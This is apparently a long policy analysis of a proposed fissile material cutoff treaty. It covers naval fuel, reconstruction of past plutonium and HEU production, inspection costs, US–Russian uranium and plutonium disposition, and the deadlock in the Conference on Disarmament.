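Navies keep the design of their fuel secret because it could reveal how their reactors perform. Inspectors therefore can't measure the fuel freely, and they can't reach it at all once it is inside a submarine. PRIF, a peace research institute in Frankfurt, warned in the 1990s that unchecked production of fissile material for naval fuel would be a large loophole that most negotiating parties would be unlikely to accept.

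The NPT already has a smaller gap for naval fuel, because it lets a state without nuclear weapons take uranium out of safeguards to fuel a submarine. No state had done so by 2008, but Brazil expected to, and was working out with the IAEA how to show that no material went missing without disclosing its design. Ford feared that several countries might suddenly claim an interest in naval reactors. A cutoff that left naval fuel unchecked would make such claims harder to challenge.

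IPFM's proposed treaty would have states declare the HEU they hold for naval reactors, including existing stocks, and promise never to use it in weapons. IPFM proposed what it called a partial approach to verifying this. There is some precedent for measuring secret objects. From 1996 to 2002, American, Russian and IAEA experts developed a way to confirm that a closed container held more than a set amount of weapon-grade plutonium without revealing anything else about the contents, but they did not do the same for HEU.

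The simplest solution would be to stop using HEU at sea. Uranium below 20% U-235 falls outside both draft treaties, so a navy that used it would need no exemption. Brazil chose low-enriched fuel for its planned submarine, but the United States is moving in the opposite direction with its planned pilot plant.

### Reconstructing past production

A treaty that covered stocks would need a reliable starting figure for each country. Nuclear archaeology is the use of physical traces and operating records to estimate how much fissile material a state has made.

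The best-established method applies to reactors whose cores contain graphite. Neutrons turn uranium in the fuel into plutonium, and they also change the isotopes of trace impurities in the graphite. Researchers can measure those changes in small samples to calculate how many neutrons passed through the graphite, and thus how much plutonium the reactor made over its lifetime. The method does not require a detailed operating history, though one makes the estimate more precise (Gesh 2004, *A Graphite Isotope Ratio Method*).

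Gasner and Glaser's *Nuclear Archaeology for Heavy-Water-Moderated Plutonium Production Reactors* looks at extending the method to reactors that use heavy water instead of graphite. This would be valuable because India, Pakistan and Israel are all thought to rely on such reactors for weapons plutonium.

More recent work gives somewhat less reason for confidence in the precision of these estimates. Jung and Göttsche (2022), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Plutonium Production Estimates Based on the Isotope Ratio Method*, calculated how errors in the inputs affect the final estimate. They found that uncertain nuclear data and missing details of a reactor's history, such as how long its fuel stayed in use, can significantly change the result. This may make it difficult to tell whether an estimate matches a state's declaration.

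Without access the uncertainty is far greater:

| Estimate | Central figure or range | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| China's plutonium production, 2003 | 2–5 tonnes | The top of the range is 2.5 times the bottom |
| World HEU stock, 2008 | 1,670 tonnes | 300 tonnes either way |
| Russia's weapons HEU, 2025 | 672 tonnes | 120 tonnes either way |

*China's figure comes from a paper by Wright and Gronlund, the world figure from IPFM and Russia's from the tables in Kristensen and Korda.*

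*A History of China's Plutonium Production* (Wright and Gronlund, 2003) estimates that China produced 2 to 5 tonnes of plutonium for weapons, enough for 500 to 1,250 warheads at 4 kg each. Wright and Gronlund had to rely partly on analogies with American and Russian reactors. *China's Historical Plutonium Production* (Swegle and Yeaw) has since reassessed the programme's output to estimate the largest arsenal it could support. China made its weapons plutonium in two graphite reactors, so samples from their cores could narrow the range considerably if China allowed sampling.

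Even good access would leave gaps that matter to a treaty on stocks. The United States made 103.4 tonnes of plutonium. If inspectors could establish that total to within 2%, they would still be unsure of about 2 tonnes, more than three times Pakistan's weapons stock. They would then have to subtract the amounts used in tests, lost in waste or sent abroad, each with its own error. Britain, with full access to its own records, still had a discrepancy equal to 1.7% of all the plutonium Aldermaston had acquired.

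A given percentage error matters less in a regional agreement because the stockpiles are smaller. An error of 2% in Pakistan's 0.62 tonnes of plutonium would be about 12 kg, enough for three warheads. But most of Pakistan's potential warheads depend on HEU, and methods for reconstructing HEU production are less developed than those for plutonium.

Dismantling production facilities makes a halt harder to reverse, but it can also destroy the evidence that nuclear archaeology uses to verify the earlier stock. France crushed and blended the barriers from its Pierrelatte enrichment plant, so they can no longer show much about what each unit produced. Removing the graphite from France's reactors at Marcoule could destroy evidence unless someone keeps samples.

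Ford recognised that a treaty covering all stocks would be easier to verify than one covering only new production, because inspectors would not have to sort old material from new. But he thought nuclear-armed states would never agree to open their weapons programmes that far, so the more verifiable treaty probably could not be negotiated.

### Key plants or the whole fuel cycle

Inspectors could concentrate on the few plants that can make fissile material, or they could follow nuclear material through the entire industry, as they do in states without nuclear weapons. *Resourcing FM(C)T Inspections* (Mian, 2018) compares the main cost studies. The table shows figures that Bruno Pellaud, a former head of IAEA safeguards, published in 2010 to update the agency's 1995 estimate.

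| What inspectors would cover | Facilities | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment and reprocessing plants, and sites with separated fissile material | 195 | $90 million |
| The same, plus large reactors and spent fuel | 645 | $120 million |
| The whole fuel cycle | 995 | $140 million |

*Figures from Mian.*

Full coverage would mean inspecting five times as many facilities but would raise the cost by only a little over half. The first 195 facilities would cost an average of about $460,000 each, and the other 800 only about $62,500 each. Dougherty and colleagues found a similar pattern, estimating 35,000 days of inspection work a year for the full system and 29,000 if inspectors covered only the most relevant plants at the same intensity. Up to three-quarters of the work would be at 19 large reprocessing plants. Inspecting less thoroughly would save much more time, reducing the total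 to 10,000 days.

Wider coverage would also make hidden plants harder to run. PRIF explained that checking reactors could reveal secret production of spent fuel, from which a state might extract plutonium. Tracking low-enriched uranium would make it harder to supply a secret HEU plant, since partly enriched uranium needs much less further enrichment. The IAEA preferred the full system in 1995 because it thought the cheaper alternatives would give significantly less assurance.

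The cost would still be very large for the agency, which in 1993 carried out only 8,200 days of inspection work worldwide on a safeguards budget of about $71 million. But it would be small for the governments concerned. Pellaud estimated that the full system would cost €150 million a year, so the €6 billion cost of France's dismantling programme is equal to about 40 years of running it.

These figures are old, and none of the detailed studies included North Korea. Dougherty and colleagues estimated that a third of the work would be in France and Britain, and hoped Euratom might do some of it, but Britain has since left Euratom. On the other hand, many of the plants they counted have closed, and IPFM thought in 2008 that the cost could be below the IAEA's existing safeguards budget. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, has questioned whether the IAEA is the right body to do the work,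 given its technical and organisational limits.

### What outsiders know about today's halts

Outsiders can be most confident of a halt at plutonium production reactors. The American, Russian and French ones are large and in known locations, and satellites could detect the heat from a restart. The histories of the American reactors and demolition work on the French ones add to that confidence.

Civilian plutonium is harder to rule out as a source of weapons material, especially in Britain. IPFM does not count Britain's 116.8 tonnes among the holdings under international inspection, so other governments mostly have to rely on Britain's assurance that none of it goes into weapons.

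Outsiders know least about HEU, and the four states keep nearly all of theirs closed to inspectors. No outsider can follow where all of Russia's new HEU goes. If Russia added 200 kg a year to its weapons stock, Pakistan's estimated rate, the additions would take 600 years to reach the present uncertainty of 120 tonnes.

North Korea's case shows how unreliable a declared halt can be when inspectors have no lasting access. In 2008 IPFM listed North Korea among the countries that had officially ended production for weapons, and that June the country demolished the cooling tower of its plutonium reactor at Yongbyon. Yet outside experts now believe it is producing plutonium for weapons again.

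## Has surplus weapons material been put beyond use?

Russia diluted 500 tonnes of HEU from its weapons and had shipped the resulting power-reactor fuel to the United States by the end of 2013. A similar plan for each country to dispose of 34 tonnes of plutonium failed. In May 2025 the United States stopped preparing most of its surplus plutonium for burial and decided to offer it to private companies. Russia formally left the plutonium agreement five months later, and most of the plutonium could still go into weapons.

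### Why a halt needs disposition

Surplus material is weapons material that a state has declared it no longer needs for weapons. The declaration does not change the material itself. Disposition means converting the material into a form, or putting it to a use, that makes it hard to return to weapons.

A production halt does not affect surplus material, so a state that keeps it can expand its arsenal without producing more fissile material. France intends to do this with material from retired warheads. The United States could do it on a much larger scale. At 4 kg per warhead, the 49.4 tonnes of plutonium it has set aside would be enough for about 12,000 warheads, in addition to the 9,600 it could make from the plutonium still available for weapons.

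Disposing of surplus material also makes a production halt easier to trust. If a state had disposed of all the fissile material it didn't need for its present warheads, it would have to restart its plants before it could build many more, and other governments might notice.

### How the uranium deal came about

In October 1991 Thomas Neff, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested in the New York Times that the United States buy or barter for the material in Soviet warheads. Storing it was already a problem. That month Viktor Mikhailov, then a deputy minister for atomic power, said in Washington that dismantling 15,000 warheads would take $2 billion for new storage facilities alone, according to Budjeryn, Saradzhyan and Tobey's *25 Years of Nuclear Security Cooperation* (2017).

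On 31 August 1992, seven weeks after promising to produce no more material for weapons, President Bush announced that the United States and Russia had initialled an agreement on the disposition of weapons uranium. In his *Statement on the Russia-United States Agreement on the Disposition of Uranium* (Bush, 1992), he said it would keep the uranium out of the wrong hands and provide money for economic reform. He also said American power stations would get cheaper fuel and Russia would spend part of the proceeds on making reactors safer.

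The two countries signed the 20-year agreement, which became known as Megatons to Megawatts, in February 1993. Bush had expected the Department of Energy to buy the fuel, but the US Enrichment Corporation bought it instead under a 1994 contract with Techsnabexport, which acted for the Russian government. The US government later privatised the corporation as USEC.

The first shipment was in 1995 and the last reached Baltimore on 10 December 2013, according to IPFM's *Last HEU-LEU program shipment to leave Russia* (2013). IPFM equates the 500 tonnes with about 20,000 weapons, or 25 kg each.

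### What happened to each tonne

Russia diluted the HEU from 90% U-235 to 4 or 5%, according to UNIDIR's *Disposition of Excess Russian Weapon HEU and Plutonium*. The 500 tonnes of HEU became 15,259 tonnes of low-enriched uranium for fuel, according to World Nuclear News' *Russia completes Megatons to Megawatts work*. Russia therefore mixed each tonne of HEU with about 29.5 tonnes of other uranium.

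The amount of U-235 has to be the same before and after mixing. If the product contained 4.5%, the calculation for one tonne is:

- U-235 in the product: 30.5 tonnes × 4.5% = 1.37 tonnes
- U-235 from the HEU: 1 tonne × 90% = 0.90 tonnes
- U-235 from the other uranium: 1.37 − 0.90 = 0.47 tonnes
- Enrichment of the other uranium: 0.47 ÷ 29.5 = 1.6%

This is more than twice the 0.7% in natural uranium. Russia had enriched the diluting uranium beforehand, starting from tails, the depleted uranium left over from earlier enrichment. World Nuclear News reported that the plant at Zelenogorsk used about half its capacity for this work. If diluted with natural uranium, a tonne of HEU would have made only about 23.5 tonnes of product.

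Dilution makes uranium unusable in a weapon until someone enriches it again. By the standard enrichment formula, producing one tonne of 90% HEU from uranium diluted to 4.5% would take about 24 tonnes of that uranium and 46,000 separative work units. Starting from natural uranium would take about 200,000 units, so roughly three-quarters of the work has already been done. Russia, with its enrichment industry, could have reversed the dilution fairly easily if it had kept the diluted uranium, but not once that uranium was in American reactors.

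### Payments, monitors and electricity

USEC's purchases came to $8 billion, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Final Shipment Completes Megatons to Megawatts Program* (2013). But *Warheads-for-fuel U.S.-Russian program completed* (2013), citing the Russian news agency RIA Novosti, put Russia's earnings at $17 billion. The United States also transferred natural uranium to Russia under the deal, according to World Nuclear News' *Megatons to Megawatts program concludes*. Russia could use or sell that uranium, which may explain much of the difference. Even the lower figure is $16 million per tonne of HEU, or $400,000 for each warhead's worth.

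The United States had the right to check that Russia was diluting the uranium, and Russia had the right to check that the uranium was going into civilian fuel. American monitoring in Russia began in 1996. Monitoring in the United States was to continue until all the Russian material had left the listed sites, according to slides by Thomas (2013) for the NNSA, and deliveries to fuel manufacturers were likely to run into 2015.

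The Americans learned little from monitoring the dilution about how much highly enriched uranium Russia still had. The uncertainty in outside estimates of that stock still equals almost a quarter of the amount Russia diluted.

The fuel generated nearly 10% of American electricity for fifteen years, about half of all nuclear output, according to an NNSA statement in the Los Alamos Daily Post's *20-Year Partnership Converts 20,000 Russian Nuclear Warheads into Fuel for U.S. Electricity*. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Megatons to Megawatts program will conclude at the end of 2013* (2013) gives a lower figure, with the uranium meeting about one-third of American reactors' enrichment needs over the life of the programme. That average includes the early years, when deliveries were only beginning.

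Russia still has about 680 tonnes of HEU, so the programme removed roughly two-fifths of what it would otherwise hold. A separate project had diluted another 16.8 tonnes by the end of 2014. As far as IPFM knows, Russia has not declared any of its remaining HEU to be non-military or reserved for its navy. In 2012, Russia resumed making HEU for research and breeder reactors while it was still diluting the old material.

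### The American surplus and the plutonium agreement

The United States had also declared some of its own highly enriched uranium and plutonium surplus. It set aside much of the uranium for its navy, but that uranium remains usable in weapons until it goes into a reactor. The plutonium had no comparable use.

In December 1996 the Department of Energy announced two methods it might use to dispose of surplus plutonium, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Department of Energy announcements* (1996). One was to fix the plutonium in glass or ceramic for burial. The other was to mix it with uranium to make mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel, burn the fuel in existing reactors and leave the spent fuel unprocessed. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary promised that surplus plutonium would never again go into weapons. Her department expected to start disposing of it in about 2004, but warned that the costs and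 technical problems of both methods were uncertain.

The United States and Russia signed the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement in August and September 2000, each agreeing to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium. At 4 kg per warhead, the combined 68 tonnes would have been enough for 17,000 weapons. NTI's *Russia's Policies and Approach to Plutonium Management, Use and Disposition* (2024) describes the agreement as a way to move weapons plutonium into civilian energy production. In Russia, weapons and civilian plutonium had otherwise stayed in separate systems.

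A protocol signed in 2006 dealt with civil liability, according to Interfax's *Putin signs law on Russia's withdrawal from plutonium disposition agreement with U.S* (2025). A second protocol in 2010 kept the amount at 34 tonnes for each side. Under the amended agreement, Russia was to burn its weapons plutonium in breeder reactors. The two sides set 2018 as a non-binding target for starting, fourteen years after the date the Americans had expected in 1996.

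Sources disagree on whether the agreement ever came into force. The Moscow Times' *Russia Moves to Formally Exit Landmark U.S. Plutonium Disposal Pact* (2025) says it did in 2011, but IPFM's *Russia withdraws from the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* (2025) argues that it never did. President Medvedev signed Russia's ratification law in June 2011, but it was to take effect ten days after official publication, and Russia never published it. The dispute made little practical difference, because neither country met the 2018 target.

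### From reactor fuel to burial

The United States began building a MOX fuel plant at Savannah River but abandoned it after spending about $7 billion. It decided instead to dilute the plutonium and bury it at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico. The plan came to cover 40 tonnes, the 34 in the agreement plus another 6.

Russia objected that the United States had changed the method on its own, and Russia's technical case was reasonable. Burning plutonium in a reactor changes its mix of isotopes and leaves what remains inside highly radioactive spent fuel. Dilution does neither, so the owner could dig the material up and chemically separate weapon-grade plutonium from it.

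Digging up a waste site would be a strange way to rebuild an arsenal. The United States has thousands of old plutonium cores in storage that it could use much sooner, and other governments might notice the digging. ExchangeMonitor also reported that American officials had said the IAEA would monitor the disposal of all 40 tonnes.

### How Russia left

President Putin suspended the agreement in October 2016, citing "unfriendly actions" by the United States. IPFM attributes the suspension largely to the change of method. But the Kremlin also demanded relief from sanctions and a reversal of NATO's expansion, which were unrelated to plutonium, so a return to reactor fuel probably would not have brought Russia back.

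In April 2018 the US State Department said that neither the United States nor Russia had violated the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Russia, U.S. Have Not Violated Plutonium Disposal Agreement, State Dept. Says* (2018). In practice, Russia still was not participating in it. Russia's parliament approved a formal withdrawal in October 2025, and Putin signed the law on 27 October. The law's text, translated in IPFM's *Law On Denunciation of the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* (2025), includes no reasons for the withdrawal.

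In his 2016 decree, Putin also ruled out using the plutonium covered by the agreement in weapons or for any other military purpose. The 2025 law neither revokes nor mentions that decree, so IPFM thinks the promise still applies, although its legal status is unclear. Putin or a successor could presumably cancel it with another decree.

### What Russia still has

None of the plutonium that Russia keeps out of weapons is physically beyond their reach. It falls into three groups.

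| Russian plutonium | Tonnes | What keeps it out of weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Separated from power reactor fuel | 66.1 | Russia declares it civilian, but has made no explicit promise about its use |
| From weapons, under the 2000 agreement | 25 | Putin's 2016 decree |
| From the last production reactors | 15 | The 1997 agreement with the United States |
| **Total** | **106.1** | |

*Figures from IPFM for the beginning of 2025.*

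The 25 tonnes are less than the 34 Russia agreed to dispose of. The other 9 presumably came from the last production reactors, whose plutonium IPFM lists separately.

IPFM gives Russia's total plutonium outside weapons as 116.1 tonnes, 10 more than the three parts add up to. This is almost certainly a misprint for 106.1. With 106.1, the national figures add up to 428.8 tonnes, which rounds to IPFM's world total of 430. With 116.1, they add up to 438.8. Russia's whole stock is about 193 tonnes, so subtracting 106.1 leaves about 87 for weapons, close to IPFM's own estimate of 88, while subtracting 116.1 would leave only 77.

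The error matters because 10 tonnes is enough for 2,500 warheads. IPFM's figures for a year earlier also support the lower total, since the same three groups then added up to 104.9 tonnes.

Russia burns civilian plutonium in a breeder reactor. This reduces its total plutonium stock but uses up none of the weapons plutonium that the reactor was supposed to consume.

### The American decision of May 2025

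On 23 May 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to halt its programme to dilute and bury surplus plutonium, except where it had legal obligations to South Carolina. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Reinvigorating the Nuclear Industrial Base* (2025), replaced that programme with one to process the plutonium and offer it to companies as fuel for advanced reactors. Trump also told the department to revise its policy on excess uranium, taking into account the needs of nuclear weapons modernisation.

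In October 2025 the Department of Energy invited companies to apply for about 20 tonnes of plutonium. In March 2026 it decided to reopen HB-Line, a processing facility at Savannah River that had been idle since 2018, to help turn surplus plutonium into MOX fuel. The restart will take several years. According to the department's *DOE's Office of Environmental Management Restarts One-of-a-Kind Facility in South Carolina* (2026), reopening the facility will bring plutonium disposition forward by 10 to 13 years and save up to $350 million.

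In April, the US Department of Energy chose Oklo, Exodys Energy, SHINE Technologies, Standard Nuclear and Flibe Energy for talks on using surplus plutonium as fuel, according to S&P Global's *US DOE negotiating with reactor developers to use surplus plutonium for fuel* (2026). Negotiations began on 27 May and were still under way on 22 June (Department of Energy, 2026). The department does not appear to have announced a final allocation since. Oklo and Standard Nuclear have agreed to explore working together on facilities, licensing and transport, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Oklo signs MOU with Standard Nuclear to explore plutonium recycling* (2026).

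Under the programme, companies must pay to design, build, run and dismantle their processing facilities. The Department of Energy promises binding safeguards, continuous monitoring and independent oversight. Its announcement doesn't mention the IAEA, which was to monitor the programme that Trump ended.

If the companies burn the plutonium, that will fully count as disposition, and Russia's old objection to burial will no longer apply. But no reactor in the United States can currently run on this fuel, according to Kovac's *Trump plan to give start-ups plutonium harvested from Cold War–era nuclear weapons* (2026). Until one can, the programme may move weapon-grade plutonium to more places without destroying any.

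Three parties in South Carolina and New Mexico, two of them campaign groups, have threatened legal action. Their lawyers wrote to the department on 8 September 2026, arguing that it must hold a public environmental review before giving away 19.7 tonnes of plutonium. According to the announcement of the letter, reprinted in nuclear-news' *Public Interest Groups Warn National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) on Plutonium Giveaway* (2026), there is no justified demand for plutonium fuel. The campaigners are not neutral, but the government's experience with MOX supports their doubts about cost.

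The companies would receive about two-fifths of the 49.4 tonnes. Some of the other 30 tonnes may still be buried because of obligations to South Carolina, but the order leaves no clear way to dispose of the rest if industry doesn't want it.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is turning the abandoned MOX plant into a factory for new plutonium cores. In October 2026 it set a cost baseline of $23.5 billion for the main building, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA sets $23.5 billion baseline for SRPPF main building* (2026). That is over three times what the government spent on the failed attempt to dispose of surplus plutonium there, though it does not mean that the surplus will go back into weapons.

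### Why uranium succeeded and plutonium failed

USEC could resell the diluted Russian uranium because power companies already bought low-enriched uranium and could use the Russian product in their existing reactors. Plutonium costs so much to turn into fuel that the American government could not find a profitable use for it. The government spent $7 billion on the MOX plant, or about $206 million for each of the 34 tonnes of plutonium, compared with the $16 million USEC paid per tonne of highly enriched uranium.

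That comparison exaggerates the gap, because a warhead needs much less plutonium than HEU. The MOX plant cost about $820,000 for each warhead's worth of plutonium, only twice the price of a warhead's worth of HEU. But the uranium purchase provided fuel that USEC could sell, and the MOX plant produced none.

Physics explains much of this difference. Uranium-238 is abundant, and blending it with HEU makes the HEU unusable in a weapon without further enrichment. Plutonium has no equivalent, because even reactor-grade plutonium works in weapons and chemists can separate plutonium from any material mixed with it. A government therefore has to burn it in reactors or put it somewhere hard to reach, and both require expensive new facilities.

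The uranium deal was also simpler politically. Only Russia had to give up material, and it received money for each delivery. Under the plutonium agreement, both sides had to dispose of equal amounts at their own plants, so either could use the other's delays or changes of plan as a reason to stop.

Worsening relations ended the plutonium agreement, but cost and technical difficulty better explain why it was already so far behind. Disposition had not begun by 2010, when the two governments were still willing to renegotiate the terms.

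The delay left the plutonium agreement vulnerable when relations broke down, whereas the uranium programme had just finished. According to Budjeryn and colleagues, Russia told the United States in November 2014, eleven months after the last uranium shipment arrived, that it would approve no new nuclear security projects for the following year. If the dilution had run a few years late, some of the 500 tonnes of uranium might still be in Russia.

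## Is the deadlock caused by the Conference on Disarmament or by its members?

The members are mostly to blame, although the Conference's rules make it easy to block talks. The Conference decides by consensus, so one state can stop talks before they begin, and Pakistan has done so since 2009. But China, the United States and others held up the same talks earlier for different reasons. In 2025, when a UN committee voted simply to keep the treaty on the General Assembly's agenda, only three of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour. Another forum could start negotiations quickly, but probably without most of the states whose participation matters most.

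### How one member can stop talks

The Conference meets in Geneva for 24 weeks a year. The presidency rotates in English alphabetical order, with six members a year each holding it for about four weeks. A president can propose decisions but can't impose them. North Korea was one of the six presidents in 2022.

All 65 members have to accept each decision, or at least not object to it. To conclude a treaty, they need several decisions in a row:

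1. an agenda, at the start of each year
2. a programme of work, which determines what they will negotiate or only discuss
3. a chair and a timetable for each working body
4. the text of the treaty

An objection at any of these stages is enough to stop the process. Programmes of work also expire. The 2022 programme applied "only to the 2022 session", according to the NPT Briefing Book's *Documents of the Conference on Disarmament* (2026), a collection of official texts. A state that wants talks therefore has to win over every other member again each year.

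Even a programme limited to discussion can take months to agree on. The Conference on Disarmament (2024) reported that it adopted its agenda on 23 January that year but agreed on a programme only on 13 June, in the fifteenth of its 24 weeks. It made a separate decision six days later to appoint chairs and set a timetable. The Conference also decides by consensus which non-members may attend. Of the 39 that asked to take part in 2024, it admitted 22 and could not agree on the other 17.

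The Conference's agenda does not mention fissile material, but members can take up a cutoff under broad headings such as "cessation of the nuclear arms race and nuclear disarmament". The agenda alone does not commit them to negotiate anything.

### The mandate that let both sides agree

Gerald Shannon's 1995 mandate left the dispute over existing stocks unresolved. It called for a committee to negotiate a ban on "production", the word used in the General Assembly's 1993 resolution, but his accompanying report allowed delegations to raise the issue of stocks.

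This let both sides accept the mandate without conceding anything in advance. States that wanted to ban only future production could point to the mandate's wording, while Pakistan, Egypt and others could expect to argue later for including existing stocks.

But the mandate promised only a discussion of stocks. Once talks began, any state could still refuse to include them in the treaty, because the committee would also work by consensus. The ambiguity was useful only while each side thought it might win the argument later. Pakistan eventually stopped believing it could win and rejected the mandate.

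### Who blocked the talks, and why

The Conference accepted the Shannon mandate in March 1995, but the committee did not start work. Many members were busy with the nuclear test ban treaty until 1996. India and other non-aligned states also wanted parallel negotiations on a timetable for nuclear disarmament, which the nuclear-weapon states refused.

The deadlock broke briefly in 1998. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons that May, came under heavy international pressure and dropped their objections to cutoff talks. On 11 August the Conference set up a committee under the Shannon mandate. The committee's authority ended with the session in September, so it had only a few weeks and produced no treaty text. The members did not agree to renew that authority in 1999.

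For the next several years, the main dispute was over outer space. China was worried about American missile defence plans and wanted negotiations to prevent an arms race in space. The United States was willing to discuss the subject but not to negotiate on it. Neither would allow negotiations on the other's preferred topic. Many non-aligned states also still wanted a committee on nuclear disarmament.

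China softened its demand in August 2003 and accepted discussions on space. Less than a year later, the United States turned against inspections, which opened a new dispute because the mandate called for an effectively verifiable treaty. The argument over space also continues. In 2025 the General Assembly again invited the Conference to set up a working group on space, by 177 votes to 2, with Israel and the United States against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

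President Obama restored American support for a verifiable treaty in April 2009. On 29 May the Conference adopted a programme of work, document CD/1864. One working group would negotiate a cutoff treaty under the Shannon mandate. Three others would discuss nuclear disarmament, outer space and assurances that states without nuclear weapons would not face nuclear attack.

Pakistan joined the consensus on the programme but did not accept the proposals for chairs and a timetable, which the members still had to agree on. The session ended in September before any working group had met. In January 2010 Pakistan began to oppose the talks openly over the question of stocks. It has also cited the Nuclear Suppliers Group's exemption for India, but this cannot fully explain why Pakistan changed its position that summer, because the exemption was already more than eight months old when Pakistan accepted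 the programme.

### Talks about talks

Since then, members have found it easier to agree on discussions than on negotiations. In 2018, 2022 and 2024 they set up groups called subsidiary bodies to discuss the whole agenda. The 2022 decision created four bodies for the first four agenda items and a fifth for the next three, with equal time for each. None dealt only with the cutoff treaty. Members also agreed that the programme did not prejudice "any past, present or future position", which helps explain why they could all accept the decision.

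The Conference's 2022 report, as reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book, has five short paragraphs. It gives the session dates and the presidents' names, but not what the five bodies discussed. In 2024 the members agreed on new bodies so late that they allowed for the work to resume in 2025.

Pakistan says the Conference made real progress in 2018, 2022 and 2025 because it moved away from the "narrow and outdated" 2009 programme. The members could work together once they stopped trying to start cutoff talks, but states that want a treaty have gained little from discussions that commit nobody to negotiate one.

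Pakistan took over the last presidency of the 2026 session on 17 August, according to Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). It could already block talks as an ordinary member, so the presidency gave it no new power to do so. Its main job as president was to get all members to agree on the annual report.

### The case for blaming the rules

New Zealand blamed the Conference's working methods, especially the need for consensus "even for procedural matters", according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 26th plenary meeting* (2025). The country also accused some states of abusing consensus to keep observers out. New Zealand and Ireland abstained on that year's resolution about the Conference, which passed by 144 votes to 1, with 22 abstentions. The previous year's resolution had passed without a vote.

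Votes at the General Assembly seem to support New Zealand's view. In 2025 the Assembly adopted its decision on the cutoff treaty by 166 votes to 2, with 9 abstentions. Only Iran and Pakistan had voted against it in committee, according to the United Nations, and the totals suggest that they voted the same way in the Assembly. The committee also voted by 144 to 1, with 5 abstentions, to keep the paragraph that mentioned the 2009 programme, and only Pakistan voted against. If the Conference decided by majority, neither Pakistan nor Iran could block talks.

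But the decision on the cutoff treaty only kept the subject on the agenda and did not call for talks to begin. Even so, most of the nuclear-armed states did not vote for it in the committee:

| Vote | Nuclear-armed states |
|---|---|
| In favour | Britain, France, India |
| Abstained | China, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| Against | Pakistan |

The three states in favour hold only about 7% of the world's plutonium in or available for weapons. A state may abstain without opposing a treaty. The United States said its votes in the committee that year partly reflected its wish for a more efficient UN, with fewer annual votes on texts that rarely change. China says it supports a treaty. Still, it is hard to believe that governments eager to negotiate would not vote to keep the subject on an agenda.

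The Assembly's later votes may show whether this has changed. In late October 2026, its First Committee passed Japan's broader resolution on nuclear disarmament by 150 votes to 7, with 25 abstentions, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). The full Assembly votes on the committee's texts later in the year, so there was not yet a final 2026 result on the cutoff treaty.

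### The case for blaming the members

Pakistan's ambassador, Tahir Hussain Andrabi, defended the Conference when he became its president. According to *International security environment deteriorated markedly* (2026), a report by Pakistan's state news agency, APP, he said that if passengers on a bus can't agree on where to go, the fault isn't with the bus. He pointed out that the same body had negotiated major treaties under essentially the same rules. Russia also blames members rather than the Conference, saying that some Western states refuse to engage in "mutually respectful and equitable dialogue".

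Both governments benefit from the consensus rule and so have a reason to defend the existing system, but their argument has merit. The Conference completed the Chemical Weapons Convention by consensus in 1992. It has since grown from about 40 members to 65, which means more possible objections, but this growth does not explain the cutoff deadlock because China, India, Pakistan and the United States were already members in 1992.

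The nuclear test ban treaty is a less helpful example for Andrabi. Pakistan's foreign ministry lists it among the achievements of the Conference and its predecessors, and the Conference did negotiate the text. But the consensus rule let India block its adoption there in August 1996. Australia then took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by majority vote the following month.

The General Assembly could adopt the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty without India's consent, but it couldn't make India join. The treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states have ratified it, including India and Pakistan, and neither has signed. Thirty years after its adoption, it is still not in force.

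The history of the cutoff talks also suggests that the problem goes beyond one country or one rule. The main objections came first from India and its non-aligned partners, then from China and the United States, and later from Pakistan. The Conference has failed to begin negotiations on anything else either, and its 2024 decision recognised a "longstanding impasse" on every agenda item. Pakistan's objection to a cutoff would not by itself prevent talks on outer space. Pakistan says it wants those talks and accuses the cutoff treaty's main supporters of blocking them.

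The rules do make these disagreements more damaging. They allow a state to block work on one subject until it gets what it wants on another, and they let other states support a treaty without showing what terms they would accept. A modest reform would require consensus for the final text but not for opening negotiations. Pakistan could still block a treaty that left out stocks, and China, India and Russia would have to state their positions on inspections. But changing the rules would itself require consensus, so any member that benefits from them could stop the reform.

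### What happened when states went elsewhere

Supporters of a cutoff could negotiate the treaty outside the Conference. They could hold their own conference, as Canada and its partners did for the 1997 landmine ban, or work under the General Assembly, as states did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.

The treaty banning nuclear weapons moved quickly once its supporters stopped working under the Conference on Disarmament's rules. In October 2016, a General Assembly committee voted 123 to 38, with 16 abstentions, to open negotiations, according to AFP's *UN votes to launch talks on nuclear weapons ban*. Britain, France, Russia and the United States voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. States adopted the treaty the following July. By 10 October 2025 it had 74 parties, according to the United Nations, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states had joined.

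| Treaty | How states adopted the text | Important states that stayed out |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test ban, 1996 | Majority vote in the General Assembly after India blocked it in the Conference | India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed |
| Landmine ban, 1997 | Separate conference of supporting states | China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States |
| Nuclear weapons ban, 2017 | Majority vote at a UN conference | All nine nuclear-armed states |

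The landmine ban was useful even without the largest military powers. Many of the states that joined destroyed their own mines, so the treaty reduced stocks and protected civilians from the beginning. A cutoff treaty among willing states would have much less effect, because nearly all of them have already promised under the NPT not to make fissile material for weapons.

The landmine ban has also come under strain. By late 2025 several parties planned to leave, including Finland, Poland and the Baltic states, which feared an attack by Russia, a country that had never joined the treaty. A government that accepts limits on its own weapons may reconsider if it feels threatened by a neighbour that has not accepted them. India and Pakistan would have the same worry about a cutoff.

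Moving the talks would also alienate states that insist on Geneva. China accepts no other forum for a cutoff treaty, and Russia has said that the existing UN disarmament bodies are broadly the right ones. If both stayed away, neither the American nor the French draft could take effect. Negotiators would have to ease the condition for entry into force, and the treaty would then cover fewer of the states it was meant to limit.

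### What a treaty without the remaining producers would be worth

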